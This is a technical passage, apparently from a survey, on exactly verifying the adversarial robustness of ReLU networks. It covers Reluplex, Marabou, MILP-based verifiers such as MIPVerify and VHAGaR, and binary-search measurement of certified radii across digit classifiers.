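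Since inputs are real numbers, the construction must also rule out values such as 1/2. For each input, Katz and colleagues add a term max(0, t − x) + max(0, x − 1 + t), where t is very small, and require it to lie between 0 and t. As printed, this condition does not exclude 1/2, because the term is 0 there. Requiring the term to equal t fixes the argument, because 0 and 1 are the only numbers from 0 to 1 that give that value. The theorem is not in doubt, and Isac cites both the 2017 paper and a later one by Sälzer and Lange (2021) for it.

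The repaired construction also shows that robustness queries are hard. Let score B be the sum of all the clause outputs and extra terms, and let score A be the constant n + k·t, where k is the number of variables. B equals A only when every part of B reaches its maximum, which happens exactly at inputs that encode a satisfying assignment. The inputs whose features all lie between 0 and 1 form the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/2 around the point whose features are all 1/2. If a tie counts as a change, a solver that quickly decided every robustness query would also quickly decide every 3-SAT problem.

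Researchers now use this kind of construction to look for bugs in verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas, each encoded as a ReLU network. The organisers know the right answer to every query in advance, which they rarely do for queries about trained networks.

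### Verifying a collision-avoidance system

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its developers had stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that take up less than 3 MB in total. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The network's prediction is the advice with the lowest score, so the inequalities for a change of prediction are the reverse of those for a network that picks the highest score.

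The first comparison tested Reluplex against general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, with a limit of four hours each. Z3 and CVC4 solved none of them, and Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three in about a second each and timed out on the other five. Reluplex solved all eight, in between 2 and 93 seconds. All eight had SAT answers, so the comparison measured how quickly each solver finds an example and gives little evidence about proving that none exists.

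The local-robustness test did require such proofs. Katz and colleagues picked five arbitrary inputs to one network and checked whether its advice changes anywhere in the ℓ∞ ball of radius δ around each input, for five values of δ. The table gives the answers and the times in seconds for three of the inputs.

| Input | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.075 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.025 | δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
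| Point 1 | SAT, 135 | SAT, 239 | SAT, 24 | UNSAT, 609 | UNSAT, 57 |
| Point 3 | UNSAT, 863 | UNSAT, 436 | UNSAT, 99 | UNSAT, 53 | UNSAT, 1 |
| Point 5 | UNSAT, 14,560 | UNSAT, 4,344 | UNSAT, 1,331 | UNSAT, 221 | UNSAT, 6 |

The stable radius at point 1 lies between 0.025 and 0.05, and Katz and colleagues put the radius at point 4 in the same range. At points 2, 3 and 5 every query returned UNSAT, so 0.1 is a certified lower bound, but the queries give no upper bound. At point 5, increasing the radius tenfold raised the solving time from six seconds to roughly four hours. A larger ball leaves more units that could be either active or inactive, and Reluplex may have to split on these units.

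Queries need not concern balls. Katz and colleagues also wrote ten properties with a separate interval for each input, and several of them require the same advice throughout a box. For one network, Reluplex proved that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when all of these hold:

- the other aircraft is between 36,000 and 60,760 feet away;
- its direction is between 0.7 and π radians from the aircraft's own heading;
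- its own heading is within 0.01 radians of the opposite direction;
- the two speeds lie within set ranges.

This box lies within the stable set of every input point inside it. One side is 24,760 feet long and another is 0.01 radians, so no single tolerance for all five inputs could describe it. The proof took 19,944 seconds, about five and a half hours. The four proofs of this kind took between five and fifty hours each.

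Reluplex disproved one property by finding an input at which one network disagreed with the lookup table, confirming a discrepancy that simulations had already shown. It timed out on a property that covered nearly the whole input range of another network. It proved a limit on one score for 41 of the 45 networks, which took about four and a half days of computation and 1.5 million splits, and timed out on the other four.

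Even so, Reluplex left most units unsplit. The deepest chain of nested splits for any property was far below 300, and after splits on about 10% of the units, tighter bounds often fixed the rest as active or inactive. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once by encoding two copies of the network, one for the original input and one for the altered input. This doubles the number of units and removes the restriction to a small input region, and it succeeded only on small networks.

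These times are from 2017. At VNN-COMP 2025, the ACAS Xu benchmark consisted of 186 queries based on the same ten properties, and Kaulen and colleagues report that verifiers had 116 seconds for each query.

### What Marabou 2.0 changed

Marabou began as a from-scratch reimplementation of Reluplex. Version 2.0, described in *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024), no longer uses the Reluplex procedure by default, but it still alternates between linear reasoning and splits.

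Marabou makes splits faster by adding a variable a = h − z, which can't be negative, for every ReLU unit. The unit is active when a = 0 and inactive when h = 0, so each side of a split only tightens the bound on an existing variable. If a split added new equations instead, simplex would have to recompute its whole table of equations, and backtracking would require a saved copy of the old table. Wu, Isac and colleagues found that adding this variable cut the simplex engine's running time by more than 50%.

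Between splits, Reluplex repairs one broken pair at a time, while Marabou's new default search, DeepSoI, adds up how badly the current values violate all the ReLU constraints and tries to reduce the total. It searches among the solutions of a relaxed problem, in which linear inequalities replace each ReLU. If the total reaches zero, the values form a real counterexample. If it doesn't, DeepSoI picks the unit whose constraint affects the total most, and Marabou splits on it. DeepSoI provably converges to a counterexample if one exists.

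Marabou also recomputes the network's bounds, layer by layer, every time the search reaches a new case. A separate component can divide the work among processors. For networks with at most ten inputs, it cuts the input region into smaller boxes and treats each as a separate query. For networks with more inputs, it splits on ReLU units by default. Marabou 2.0 handles more than ten types of non-linear constraint, up from two in the first version.

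Wu, Isac and colleagues ran Marabou 2.0 and an early version of Marabou on 745 queries from four applications, with one processor core and a one-hour limit per query. Version 2.0 was at least twice as fast on 428 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory fell from 604 MB to 57 MB. These figures don't measure how much faster version 2.0 is than Reluplex.

Users can also bound hidden units, which lets them certify regions that are neither balls nor boxes. Wu, Isac and colleagues report that researchers have used Marabou to prove that certain activation patterns always lead to the same prediction. In the example network, the pattern with both units inactive has this property, and its inputs form a wedge that extends to the left without limit. To check this, a user sets the upper bounds of z1 and z2 to 0 and asks whether h1 + h2 can reach 1.

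### Marabou in 2025 and 2026

Marabou took second place overall in the 2023 competition and scored highest among the verifiers that ran only on CPUs. Wu, Isac and colleagues still listed GPU support for Marabou as future work in 2024. Marabou is not among the seven tools that Kaulen and colleagues rank for 2025, although its team supplied one of the benchmarks. The 2025 winner, α,β-CROWN, computes bounds on a GPU and combines them with branch and bound. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the best tools are converging on this design.

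NeuralSAT, which came second in 2025, also uses a GPU, but it searches much like an SMT solver. When a combination of cases leads to a contradiction, it records a new constraint so it never tries that combination again. SAT solvers have long relied on this technique, called clause learning.

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) added clause learning to Marabou in *PICID*. Their tool uses CaDiCaL, a SAT solver, to choose which units to treat as active or inactive, and Marabou to check whether the linear constraints allow the choice. If they don't, PICID traces the contradiction back to the choices that caused it. For example, if the solver has fixed eight units but the contradiction depends only on the third and fifth, PICID rules out that pair of choices throughout the search. Reluplex can undo several splits at once, but this saves work only in the current branch.

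PICID also produces proofs of its UNSAT results that a separate program can check. Two other 2025 papers build on Marabou's own proof production. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* makes the proofs about ten times smaller, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* notes that proof size depends heavily on the number of splits.

Marabou remained in active use in 2026. Isac taught it at a workshop in July, where he listed applications in robot navigation, network congestion control and wildfire detection. He gave another tutorial on 15 September at FMCAD (2026), a conference on formal methods. The basic loop in his July slides is similar to Reluplex's. Marabou looks for values that satisfy the linear constraints, checks them against the ReLUs, and splits the problem if the check fails.

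## Computing the largest tolerable perturbation as an optimisation problem

Each Reluplex or Marabou query gives a yes-or-no answer for one region, so finding a stable radius takes a series of queries at different sizes. An optimiser can instead search for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, and the size of that perturbation is the radius. Two papers from 2017 did this with mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. Cheng and colleagues computed a single bound for all the inputs that a network confidently puts in a class. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) analysed individual images and handled much larger networks.

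### One binary variable per ReLU

The only part of a ReLU network that a linear program can't express is h = max(0, z). MILP handles it with an extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and two numbers l and u such that z always lies between them. Tjeng and colleagues use four inequalities:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·a
- h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a = 0, the first and third inequalities force h to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0, so the unit is inactive. If a = 1, the second and fourth force h to equal z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0, so the unit is active. In each case, the remaining inequality always holds because z lies between l and u.

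The solver uses branch and bound to avoid trying every combination of the binary variables. It starts with a relaxation, in which each a can be any number between 0 and 1. The relaxed problem is a linear program. Every solution of the original problem is also a solution of the relaxed one, so the relaxed minimum is never above the true minimum. The solver then picks a unit, fixes its a at 0 in one case and 1 in the other, and solves the relaxation of each. It discards a case once the relaxed minimum there is at least as large as the value of a solution it already has.

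Tighter limits on z give a tighter relaxation. For a given z, the relaxation allows h to be as large as u(z − l)/(u − l). At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows 0.5 if the limits are −1 and 1, and 5 if they are −10 and 10. With looser limits, the solver must split more units to rule out values that no real input produces. Units that the limits fix as active or inactive need no binary variable, just as they need no split in Reluplex.

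### Solving the example network

The constraints for the example network are the ones an SMT solver would receive, except that the radius ε becomes a variable t to minimise, and the four inequalities above replace each max(0, z). A solution must still satisfy h1 + h2 ≥ 1.

The two binary variables give the same four activation patterns as before. There is no solution with neither unit active. In each of the other three patterns, the smallest t is 1/2. This minimum occurs at (1/2, 1/2) when only h1 is active, at (1/2, −1/2) when only h2 is active, and at points such as (1/2, 0) when both are active.

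The minimum is 1/2, which is the stable radius. The solver also returns an input at that distance where the prediction changes. Tjeng and colleagues use the same objective for the ℓ∞ norm. For the ℓ1 norm, they give each feature its own variable and minimise the sum. The ℓ2 norm makes the objective quadratic, so it needs a solver that supports quadratic objectives.

### Maximum resilience: one bound for a whole class

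Cheng and colleagues define maximum resilience as the greatest total change that every input strongly classified as m can tolerate. To compute it, they treat both the original and the perturbed input as variables and encode the network once for each. In the first copy, the score of m must exceed every other score by at least ln α. In the second, at least k other scores must equal or exceed the score of m. The solver minimises the total change between the two inputs.

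On the example network with α = 2 and k = 1, the bound is about 0.35. One solution that gives this bound starts at about (0.15, 0) and ends at (0.5, 0), where the two scores tie. The bound also holds for unsampled inputs. Raising α excludes inputs near the boundary and increases the bound. If α is above e (about 2.72), the problem has no solution, because the margin of A never exceeds 1.

Like Katz and colleagues' two-copy encoding, this is costly. The original input can be anywhere in the input range, so the limits on each unit are wide. Cheng and colleagues use a single constant M in place of both −l and u, and compute it by passing intervals through the network layer by layer. They add three heuristics:

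- They compute tighter limits for a unit by solving a small MILP that covers only the preceding few layers.
- They split units in the early layers first, because these affect all the later ones.
- They first solve the problem for one strongly classified input. The result is an upper bound on the resilience, which limits the rest of the search.

The first two heuristics were tested on handwritten digits, using yes-or-no queries about single images with a one-hour limit. For a network with 100 hidden units, one query took 2,016 seconds with the heuristics but timed out both with a uniform M of 10,000 and with limits from intervals. The heuristics slowed down some easy queries, in one case from half a second to more than five minutes. For a network with 200 hidden units, two of the ten queries timed out with every method.

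Cheng and colleagues report maximum resilience values only for smaller control networks. One network, with 27 inputs and 15 hidden units, steers a game agent that collects apples and avoids poison. For one of its outputs, the resilience was 0.15 at α = 1.1 and 1.27 at α = 1.7, and each value took less than half a second to compute. Networks for a highway traffic simulation had 70 hidden units and took between 86 and 2,247 seconds, even with a parallelism of 360. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes needs a high α to scale. A high α makes the problem easier by leaving out inputs on which the network is less confident, so the bound doesn't cover them.

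### Tighter limits and the first exact result on MNIST

Tjeng and colleagues' verifier, MIPVerify, does more work on the limits before the main search, in a stage called presolve. It first computes loose limits quickly with interval arithmetic. If these show that a unit is always active or always inactive, MIPVerify keeps them, because tighter limits wouldn't improve the encoding. Otherwise it solves linear programs to tighten them. It also drops any class whose highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of another class.

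MIPVerify also keeps the limits tight by computing them for the ball around the image instead of the whole input range, and by using separate values for l and u. If z lies between −0.1 and 10, separate limits allow a relaxed output of up to about 0.1 at z = 0, whereas a single M of 10 allows up to 5.

In the example network, the smaller region makes the relaxation tighter. In the ball of radius 0.3, z1 and z2 lie between −0.6 and 0.6, and the relaxed h1 + h2 is at most 0.9, so one linear program proves the ball safe without a split. If the limits on z1 and z2 came from the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 1, they would be −2 and 2, and the relaxation would allow a sum of 2 even at (0, 0).

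Tjeng and colleagues removed one design choice at a time to measure its contribution, using a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLU units. The full verifier took 3.5 seconds per image on average. It took 7.8 seconds when it went straight to linear programs, 58 seconds when it computed the limits for the whole input range (plus about an hour of initial work), and 4,598 seconds when it used a single M. They expected MIPVerify to be several orders of magnitude faster than Cheng and colleagues' method, but inferred this from the last test because that method's code was not public.

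"Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming" reports that MIPVerify found minimum adversarial distortions two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex. The comparison was on small digit networks and used published Reluplex times, so the two verifiers may have run on different hardware. On the same networks, the best lower bound from faster, incomplete methods was less than half the true ℓ∞ radius.

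In the main result, MIPVerify checked a digit classifier that had been trained to be robust with Wong and Kolter's method. For each of the 10,000 MNIST test images, it either found an adversarial example within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 or proved that none exists. It found one for 4.38% of the images, and the whole run took about ten hours on eight processor cores. Before this, a strong attack had found adversarial examples for 4.11%, and the best proof had shown that at most 5.82% were vulnerable. These percentages include the 1.89% of images that the network misclassified without any perturbation, so about 2.5% were correctly classified images with a nearby adversarial example.

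The table compares performance across networks, with a time limit of 1,200 seconds. A unit is undecided if it could be either active or inactive within the ball. The radius is 0.1 for the digit networks and 8/255 for the photograph network.

| Network | ReLU units | Undecided units, mean | Mean time per image | Error without perturbation | Error with perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, convolutional, trained with a certified bound | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s | 1.89% | 4.38% |
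| Digits, same architecture, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s | 0.96% | 4.21% to 7.21% |
| Digits, one hidden layer | 500 | 298 | 312 s | 4.18% | 14.36% to 30.81% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, residual network | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15 s | 72.93% | 77.29% to 77.60% |

Solving time depends much more on the number of undecided units than on the size of the network. For the first network, the solver settled over 95% of the images without splitting a unit. The claim that the method handles networks with more than 100,000 units is based on the last row, but that network misclassifies almost three quarters of the unperturbed photographs. A network trained for robustness may have few undecided units and be easy to verify, but it may also be too inaccurate to use.

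Exact verification also found adversarial examples that an attack missed. On a digit classifier trained for a radius of 0.4, the attack found adversarial examples for 39.22% of the images, while MIPVerify found them for 48.98% and proved that the others had none.

### How both methods were overtaken

Branch and bound with bounds that are faster to compute, usually on a GPU, has since replaced MILP as the main method for large networks. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) describes MILP-style verifiers as exact in principle but poor at scaling, and reports running times that grow exponentially with the number of binary variables. The verifier in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) processes up to 2,000 subproblems at a time on a GPU and calls a MILP solver only selectively, for example on very small networks when the faster bounds fail. *FocusBranch* (2026), which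 verifies robustness to changes in a limited number of pixels, uses MILP as a last resort, and 206 of its 2,799 verified cases (7.4%) needed it.

Tight limits on hidden units still matter for newer verifiers. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) says the field had lacked a way to tighten these limits with little computation, and presents its method as filling that gap.

### Why a stopped solver still gives a bound

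A minimisation that stops early still gives a lower bound on the radius, unlike a yes-or-no query that times out. This bound is the smallest relaxed minimum among the remaining cases, because a case's relaxed minimum can't be above its true minimum. Any real counterexample the solver has found gives an upper bound.

Suppose an attack on the example network has found the counterexample (0.6, 0). The minimum t is then at most 0.6, so z1 and z2 only need to range between −1.2 and 1.2. The table compares the lower bound under these limits with the lower bound under limits of −2 and 2.

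| Splits so far | Lower bound with limits ±2 | Lower bound with limits ±1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| On h1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| On h2, where h1 is active | 0 | 0.4 |
| On h2, where h1 is inactive | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the tighter limits, a user who stops after two splits has a proof that the prediction is stable at every radius below 0.4, whereas the looser limits give no proof at that point.

The same reasoning applies to the limits themselves. Tjeng and colleagues point out that the small MILPs can give correct limits even if the solver stops early, contrary to what Cheng and colleagues state about their method. To find u, the solver maximises z, keeping track of both the largest z it has found and a proven ceiling on z. The ceiling is always safe to use as u, although it may be loose. The largest z found may be too low, and using it as u could exclude a real counterexample.

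Li and colleagues' verifier bounds the smallest margin in a ball from both sides and can stop early once the two bounds are within a chosen tolerance. For the upper bound, it replaces each binary variable with two non-negative numbers whose product must be zero, then uses a local optimiser to search for a low margin. Every solution corresponds to an actual input, up to a small numerical tolerance, so its margin is a valid upper bound even if the search misses the true minimum.

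### VHAGaR: bounds for every input of a class

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, present VHAGaR, a tool that applies early stopping to a question about all inputs, as Cheng and colleagues had done. Cheng and colleagues fix a level of confidence and compute how large a perturbation it can tolerate, whereas VHAGaR fixes the perturbation and computes how confident the network must be, as measured by the margin, to withstand it.

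On the example network, changing each input by up to 0.1 can lower the margin of A by at most 0.2. An input with a margin of exactly 0.2, such as (0.4, 0), can reach a tie at (0.5, 0). Every input of class A with a margin above 0.2 stays in class A under any such change.

A MILP solver can't directly handle the condition that every input above some margin is safe, so VHAGaR searches for the largest margin at which a perturbation still changes the prediction. Because this is a maximisation, an input whose prediction the perturbation changes gives a lower bound on the required margin, and the relaxation gives an upper bound. In a minimisation, these roles are reversed. If the solver stops early, the upper bound still certifies every input with a larger margin.

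VHAGaR is a module of MIPVerify and, like Cheng and colleagues' method, encodes the network twice. It uses two techniques to speed up the search:

- It adds constraints that link the two copies. If the perturbation blackens one pixel, any first-layer unit that doesn't read that pixel has the same value in both copies, so one binary variable can serve for both.
- It runs an attack on 10,000 inputs with a wide range of margins, looking for confident inputs that the perturbation flips. The best one gives the solver a lower bound to start from.

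On a digit classifier with 540 units, VHAGaR closed the gap between the bounds in 72 seconds, while the plain encoding left a large gap after ten minutes. In tests on six perturbations, VHAGaR was 78.6 times faster than the plain encoding but only 1.7 times faster than a version without the attack, so most of the speedup came from linking the copies.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compared VHAGaR with Marabou, which they extended with a binary search, and gave each solver three hours per problem. They expressed the bounds as percentages of the highest margin the network can give the class. The average gap between the lower and upper bounds was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou. Marabou's upper bounds in the main comparison were all at least 114%, so they certified no inputs.

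Even when the gap between the bounds is narrow, the guarantee may not be useful for real images. For a digit network with 550 units and an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.1, VHAGaR bounded the required margin between 49% and 59%. The most confident images in the dataset had margins of about 30%, so the guarantee covered no images in the dataset. For a network with 2,077 units and a perturbation of 0.05, the required margin was 25% and the most confident images had margins of 42%, so the guarantee covered at least some images.

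The required margin can be so high partly because VHAGaR considers every possible input, including images that look like noise. Excluding these would require a formal description of meaningful images, and none generally exists. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's networks have between 20 and 2,077 units, far fewer than the largest that MIPVerify handled for single images. The bounds also stayed far apart in some cases. On a clothing classifier with 550 units and an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.05, they were still 30% and 59% after nearly three hours.

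## Measuring the stable radius over many images

Unlike the MILP methods, many verifiers only check whether a network is stable within one given ball. Researchers who want the stable radius of hundreds of images therefore usually search for each radius by running a verifier on balls of different sizes. Tjeng and colleagues pointed out that this works with any verification method. With radii for enough images, researchers can compare networks, test whether a training method makes them more stable, and see how much the results vary between training runs.

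### Halving the bracket

A proof for one ball also covers every smaller ball inside it, so ε* lies between a safe radius and an unsafe one. Binary search queries the midpoint of that interval, which becomes the new lower end if the answer is UNSAT and the new upper end if it is SAT.

On the example network, radius 0 is safe because that ball contains only the original input, and the point (1, 0) shows that radius 1 is unsafe. Four queries then give:

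| Radius queried | Answer | Bracket afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | SAT | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | UNSAT | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375 | UNSAT | 0.375 to 0.5 |
| 0.4375 | UNSAT | 0.4375 to 0.5 |

The first query, at 0.5, returns SAT only if a tie counts as a change. If ties count as safe, it returns UNSAT, the next three queries (0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625) return SAT, and the bracket is 0.5 to 0.5625. Both brackets contain the true radius of 1/2. Each query halves the bracket's width, so ten queries bring it below 0.001.

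A SAT answer can shrink the bracket by more than half, because it comes with a counterexample that may be closer to the input than the radius queried. If the solver returns (0.55, 0) for the query at 0.75, the upper end can drop to 0.55.

### When a query times out

A timeout moves neither end of the bracket. If the query at 0.4375 had timed out, the bracket would have stayed at 0.375 to 0.5, and the search would have had to try another radius inside it, such as 0.40625, which might also have timed out.

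Timeouts tend to occur at radii close to the stable radius. Just below it, the smallest margin in the ball is barely positive, so the solver needs many splits to make its relaxation tight enough to prove the ball safe. Just above it, counterexamples occupy only a small part of the ball, which makes them hard to find.

Some searches treat a timeout as if it were a SAT answer. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) studies networks whose weights and activations take only two values. It doubles the radius until the solver fails to prove robustness within a time limit, then moves back towards the last proven radius. The lower end of the resulting bracket is a certified lower bound. The upper end is only a radius at which the solver did not finish a proof in time, so the stable radius may be larger. This is adequate for finding test problems that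 are hard for the solver, which is the procedure's purpose. The search in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) also picks suitably difficult radii, but it lowers the upper end only when the verifier finds a violation.

### Exact distances as a yardstick for attacks and defences

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used repeated queries to find the exact distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. When an attack finds no adversarial example near an image, this distance shows whether the network is stable there or the attack is weak. Researchers had often wrongly concluded that the network was stable. For example, over half of the defences in papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, had already been broken.

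The experiment used ten MNIST images, with each of the nine other digits as a target class, and two versions of a small network. One had ordinary training and the other had adversarial training, which includes adversarial examples in the training data. Carlini and colleagues measured distances in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a method in which an attack by Carlini and Wagner supplied a first adversarial example and a binary search with Reluplex then looked for closer ones.

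*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes the last example found as provably the closest possible. However, the proof covers only the radii at which Reluplex returned UNSAT, so the example's distance could exceed the minimum by up to the width of the final bracket.

On this small network, the attack evaluated in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* gave upper bounds close to the true minimum distance. Adversarial training, in the form proposed by Madry and colleagues, made the distance needed to change the prediction 4.2 times as large. This result does not depend on the strength of any attack, but it covers only ten images and a network small enough for Reluplex.

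Reluplex also finished on significantly more queries after adversarial training, according to reading-group slides on *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial*. Carlini and colleagues could not explain this, but they ruled out the idea that the retrained network used fewer of its ReLU units. Later experiments on larger networks found the opposite.

### Radii for twelve digit classifiers

Bosman and colleagues extend the measurement to 2,301 pairs of network and image. They aim to replace robust accuracy, the percentage of images that are provably stable at one chosen ε, as the usual summary of a network's stability. They object that someone has to choose ε in advance and that the ranking of two networks can depend on the choice. In their data, for example, the network net has a robust accuracy of 100% on training images at ε = 0.012, against 93% for the network relu_4_1024. At ε = 0.04,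 net has 49% and relu_4_1024 has 66%.

Another approach is to estimate the critical ε of every image and study how the values are distributed. The robust accuracy at a given ε is the fraction of images whose critical ε is at least that value, so the distribution gives the robust accuracy at every ε tested.

The twelve classifiers are fully connected ReLU networks with 42,000 to 2.9 million parameters and test accuracies of 75.7% to 99.6%. Bosman and colleagues took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images of MNIST and, for each network, dropped the images it misclassified. They tested 200 ℓ∞ radii from 0.001 to 0.399, in steps of 0.002. They used the verifier BaB, a branch-and-bound tool that runs on CPUs.

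They ran two queries at a time for each image, which splits the remaining range into three parts instead of two. On the example network, the first two queries would be at 1/3 and 2/3. If the query at 2/3 returned UNSAT first, the one at 1/3 would be redundant and could stop. If the query at 1/3 returned SAT first, the one at 2/3 could stop for the same reason. This narrows the range to a third of its width in the time of one query. Two queries in sequence would narrow it to a quarter but take twice as long.

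The measurements on training images reflect this trade:

| Queries at a time | Mean queries per image | Mean CPU time | Mean elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 10,162 s | 9,781 s |
| 2 | 11.8 | 12,750 s | 6,717 s |
| 4 | 18.3 | 19,582 s | 5,574 s |
| 8 | 28.5 | 27,234 s | 4,433 s |
| 16 | 22.5 | 15,657 s | 5,878 s |

A plain binary search over 200 values needs at most eight queries if every query returns an answer. Because some did not, the search took 12.7 queries on average and 74 in the worst case. The comparison between running one and two queries at a time is not entirely fair, because the runs with one query had 5,643 memory errors and those with two had 131. Every setting gave the same critical ε estimates. With two queries at a time, the whole study took 8,132 hours of CPU time, or about three and a half hours per image.

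The average estimate on test images was between 0.027 and 0.068, depending on the network. The least stable network still tolerated, on average, a change of about seven grey levels out of 255 in every pixel at once. The smallest estimate for a single image was 0.001, or a quarter of one grey level.

An image that is stable for one network is often, but not always, stable for another. Bosman and colleagues ranked the images by critical ε for each network and compared the rankings using Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The coefficient averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, and for one pair of networks it was only 0.13 on test images. The radius depends on both the network and the image, so a certificate for one network is only weak evidence about another.

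### How well a log-normal curve fits

Bosman and colleagues report that the radii follow a log-normal distribution for 11 of the 12 networks, meaning that the logarithms of the radii follow a bell curve. The exception is net_256x4, for which a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected the log-normal hypothesis. This test measures the largest vertical distance between the cumulative curve of the data and that of the proposed distribution. They also found no significant difference between the radii of training and test images for any network.

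If the fit is reliable, it saves computation, because a small sample of images determines the whole curve. But a test that fails to reject a distribution has not confirmed it, and each sample here had at most 100 images. When Bosman and colleagues repeated the measurement with 400 images for five of the networks, the test no longer supported the log-normal fit. They attribute this to the test becoming too strict for large samples, especially when the data can take only the values on a grid. Another possible explanation is that the true distribution is only approximately log-normal and 100 images were too few to reveal the difference.

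Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Robustness Margin*, examined what the assumption gains in practice. They summarise a network by the radius that all but a small share of the correctly classified images withstand, and call it the robustness margin (it is a radius, not a difference between scores). With a share of 5%, it is the radius that 95% of the images withstand. They estimate it in two ways:

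- Without assuming a distribution, they sort the measured radii and use the binomial distribution to choose two positions in the list. For 100 images and a 95% confidence level, these are the 2nd and 11th smallest radii, and the robustness margin should lie between them.
- Assuming a log-normal distribution, they compute the interval from the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms.

On three MNIST networks, with up to 850 radii each, the log-normal method needed about 100 images to identify the more robust of two networks reliably, while the other method needed at least 200. For net_256x4, one of the three, the log-normal intervals still overlapped the reference value. The saving in images is limited because a user must first know that the log-normal assumption holds, and for many other networks it does not.

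### What adversarial training changes

Bosman and colleagues retrained two of the classifiers with two kinds of adversarial training. FGSM creates each adversarial example in one step along the gradient, and PGD takes several smaller steps. They also measured a convolutional network, convMedG, after ordinary training and after PGD training at two strengths, using α,β-CROWN on a GPU and allowing an hour per query. The table shows the results on test images. The last column gives the share of images for which a timeout or an error left part of the bracket undecided.

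| Network | Training | Test accuracy | Mean certified radius | Mean verification gap | Images with interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nn | ordinary | 75.7% | 0.031 | 0.002 | 5% |
| nn | FGSM | 91.0% | 0.174 | 0.003 | 31% |
| nn | PGD | 80.2% | 0.268 | 0.003 | 35% |
| relu_4_1024 | ordinary | 94.1% | 0.073 | 0.003 | 19% |
| relu_4_1024 | FGSM | 97.8% | 0.223 | 0.003 | 36% |
| relu_4_1024 | PGD | 78.2% | 0.290 | 0.003 | 31% |
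| convMedG | ordinary | 98.6% | 0.127 | 0.016 | 78% |
| convMedG | PGD, 0.1 | 99.1% | 0.133 | 0.053 | 99% |
| convMedG | PGD, 0.3 | 98.8% | 0.288 | 0.036 | 100% |

For the first two networks, the gaps are close to the grid spacing of 0.002, so the increase in radius is well established. However, the averages leave out misclassified images. PGD training gave relu_4_1024 the largest mean radius in the table, but the trained network misclassified more than a fifth of the test images.

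Adding the mean gap to the mean certified radius gives an upper bound on the true average radius. For convMedG with ordinary training, the average is between 0.127 and 0.143. With the stronger PGD training, it is between 0.288 and 0.324, so the network clearly became more stable. With the weaker PGD training, it is between 0.133 and 0.186. This range overlaps the one for ordinary training, so it is unclear from these measurements whether the weaker training helped.

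In Bosman and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training made verification harder. For nn, the number of timeouts rose from 3 with ordinary training to 209 with FGSM and 178 with PGD. Carlini and colleagues saw a different effect with Reluplex, but the two studies used different networks and solvers, and neither establishes the cause. After adversarial training, Bosman and colleagues' search also had to examine much larger balls, in which more units are undecided.

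The log-normal fit mostly fails for the retrained digit classifiers. On test images, all four retrained fully connected versions failed the test for log-normality, although both originals had passed. For one traffic-sign network, only the adversarially trained versions passed. Bosman and colleagues found no consistent pattern across datasets and do not identify the cause.

The measurement often failed on colour photographs. For a fully connected CIFAR-10 network, no query succeeded for 30% of the test images with ordinary training and 62% with PGD training. For an ordinarily trained convolutional network, the mean certified radius was 0.000 to three decimal places and the mean gap was 0.007, or just under two grey levels. The search tested only whole grey levels, which was too coarse to resolve this network's radii. Bosman and colleagues excluded the CIFAR-10 networks from further analysis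 and concluded that complete verification took too much computation for them.

### The same network trained ten times

The measurements so far concern particular trained networks. Training involves random choices, such as the initial weights, determined by a seed that is usually arbitrary. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks on MNIST and ten to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars. Within each dataset, the networks differed only in their seeds. Training stopped when a network reached a test accuracy of 99.4% for MNIST or 84% for Mars.

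Le and Cao did not bracket the stable radius. For each network, they counted how many of 100 test images α,β-CROWN could certify at a few fixed radii, with five minutes per query. On MNIST, the results were:

| ε | Mean share certified | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
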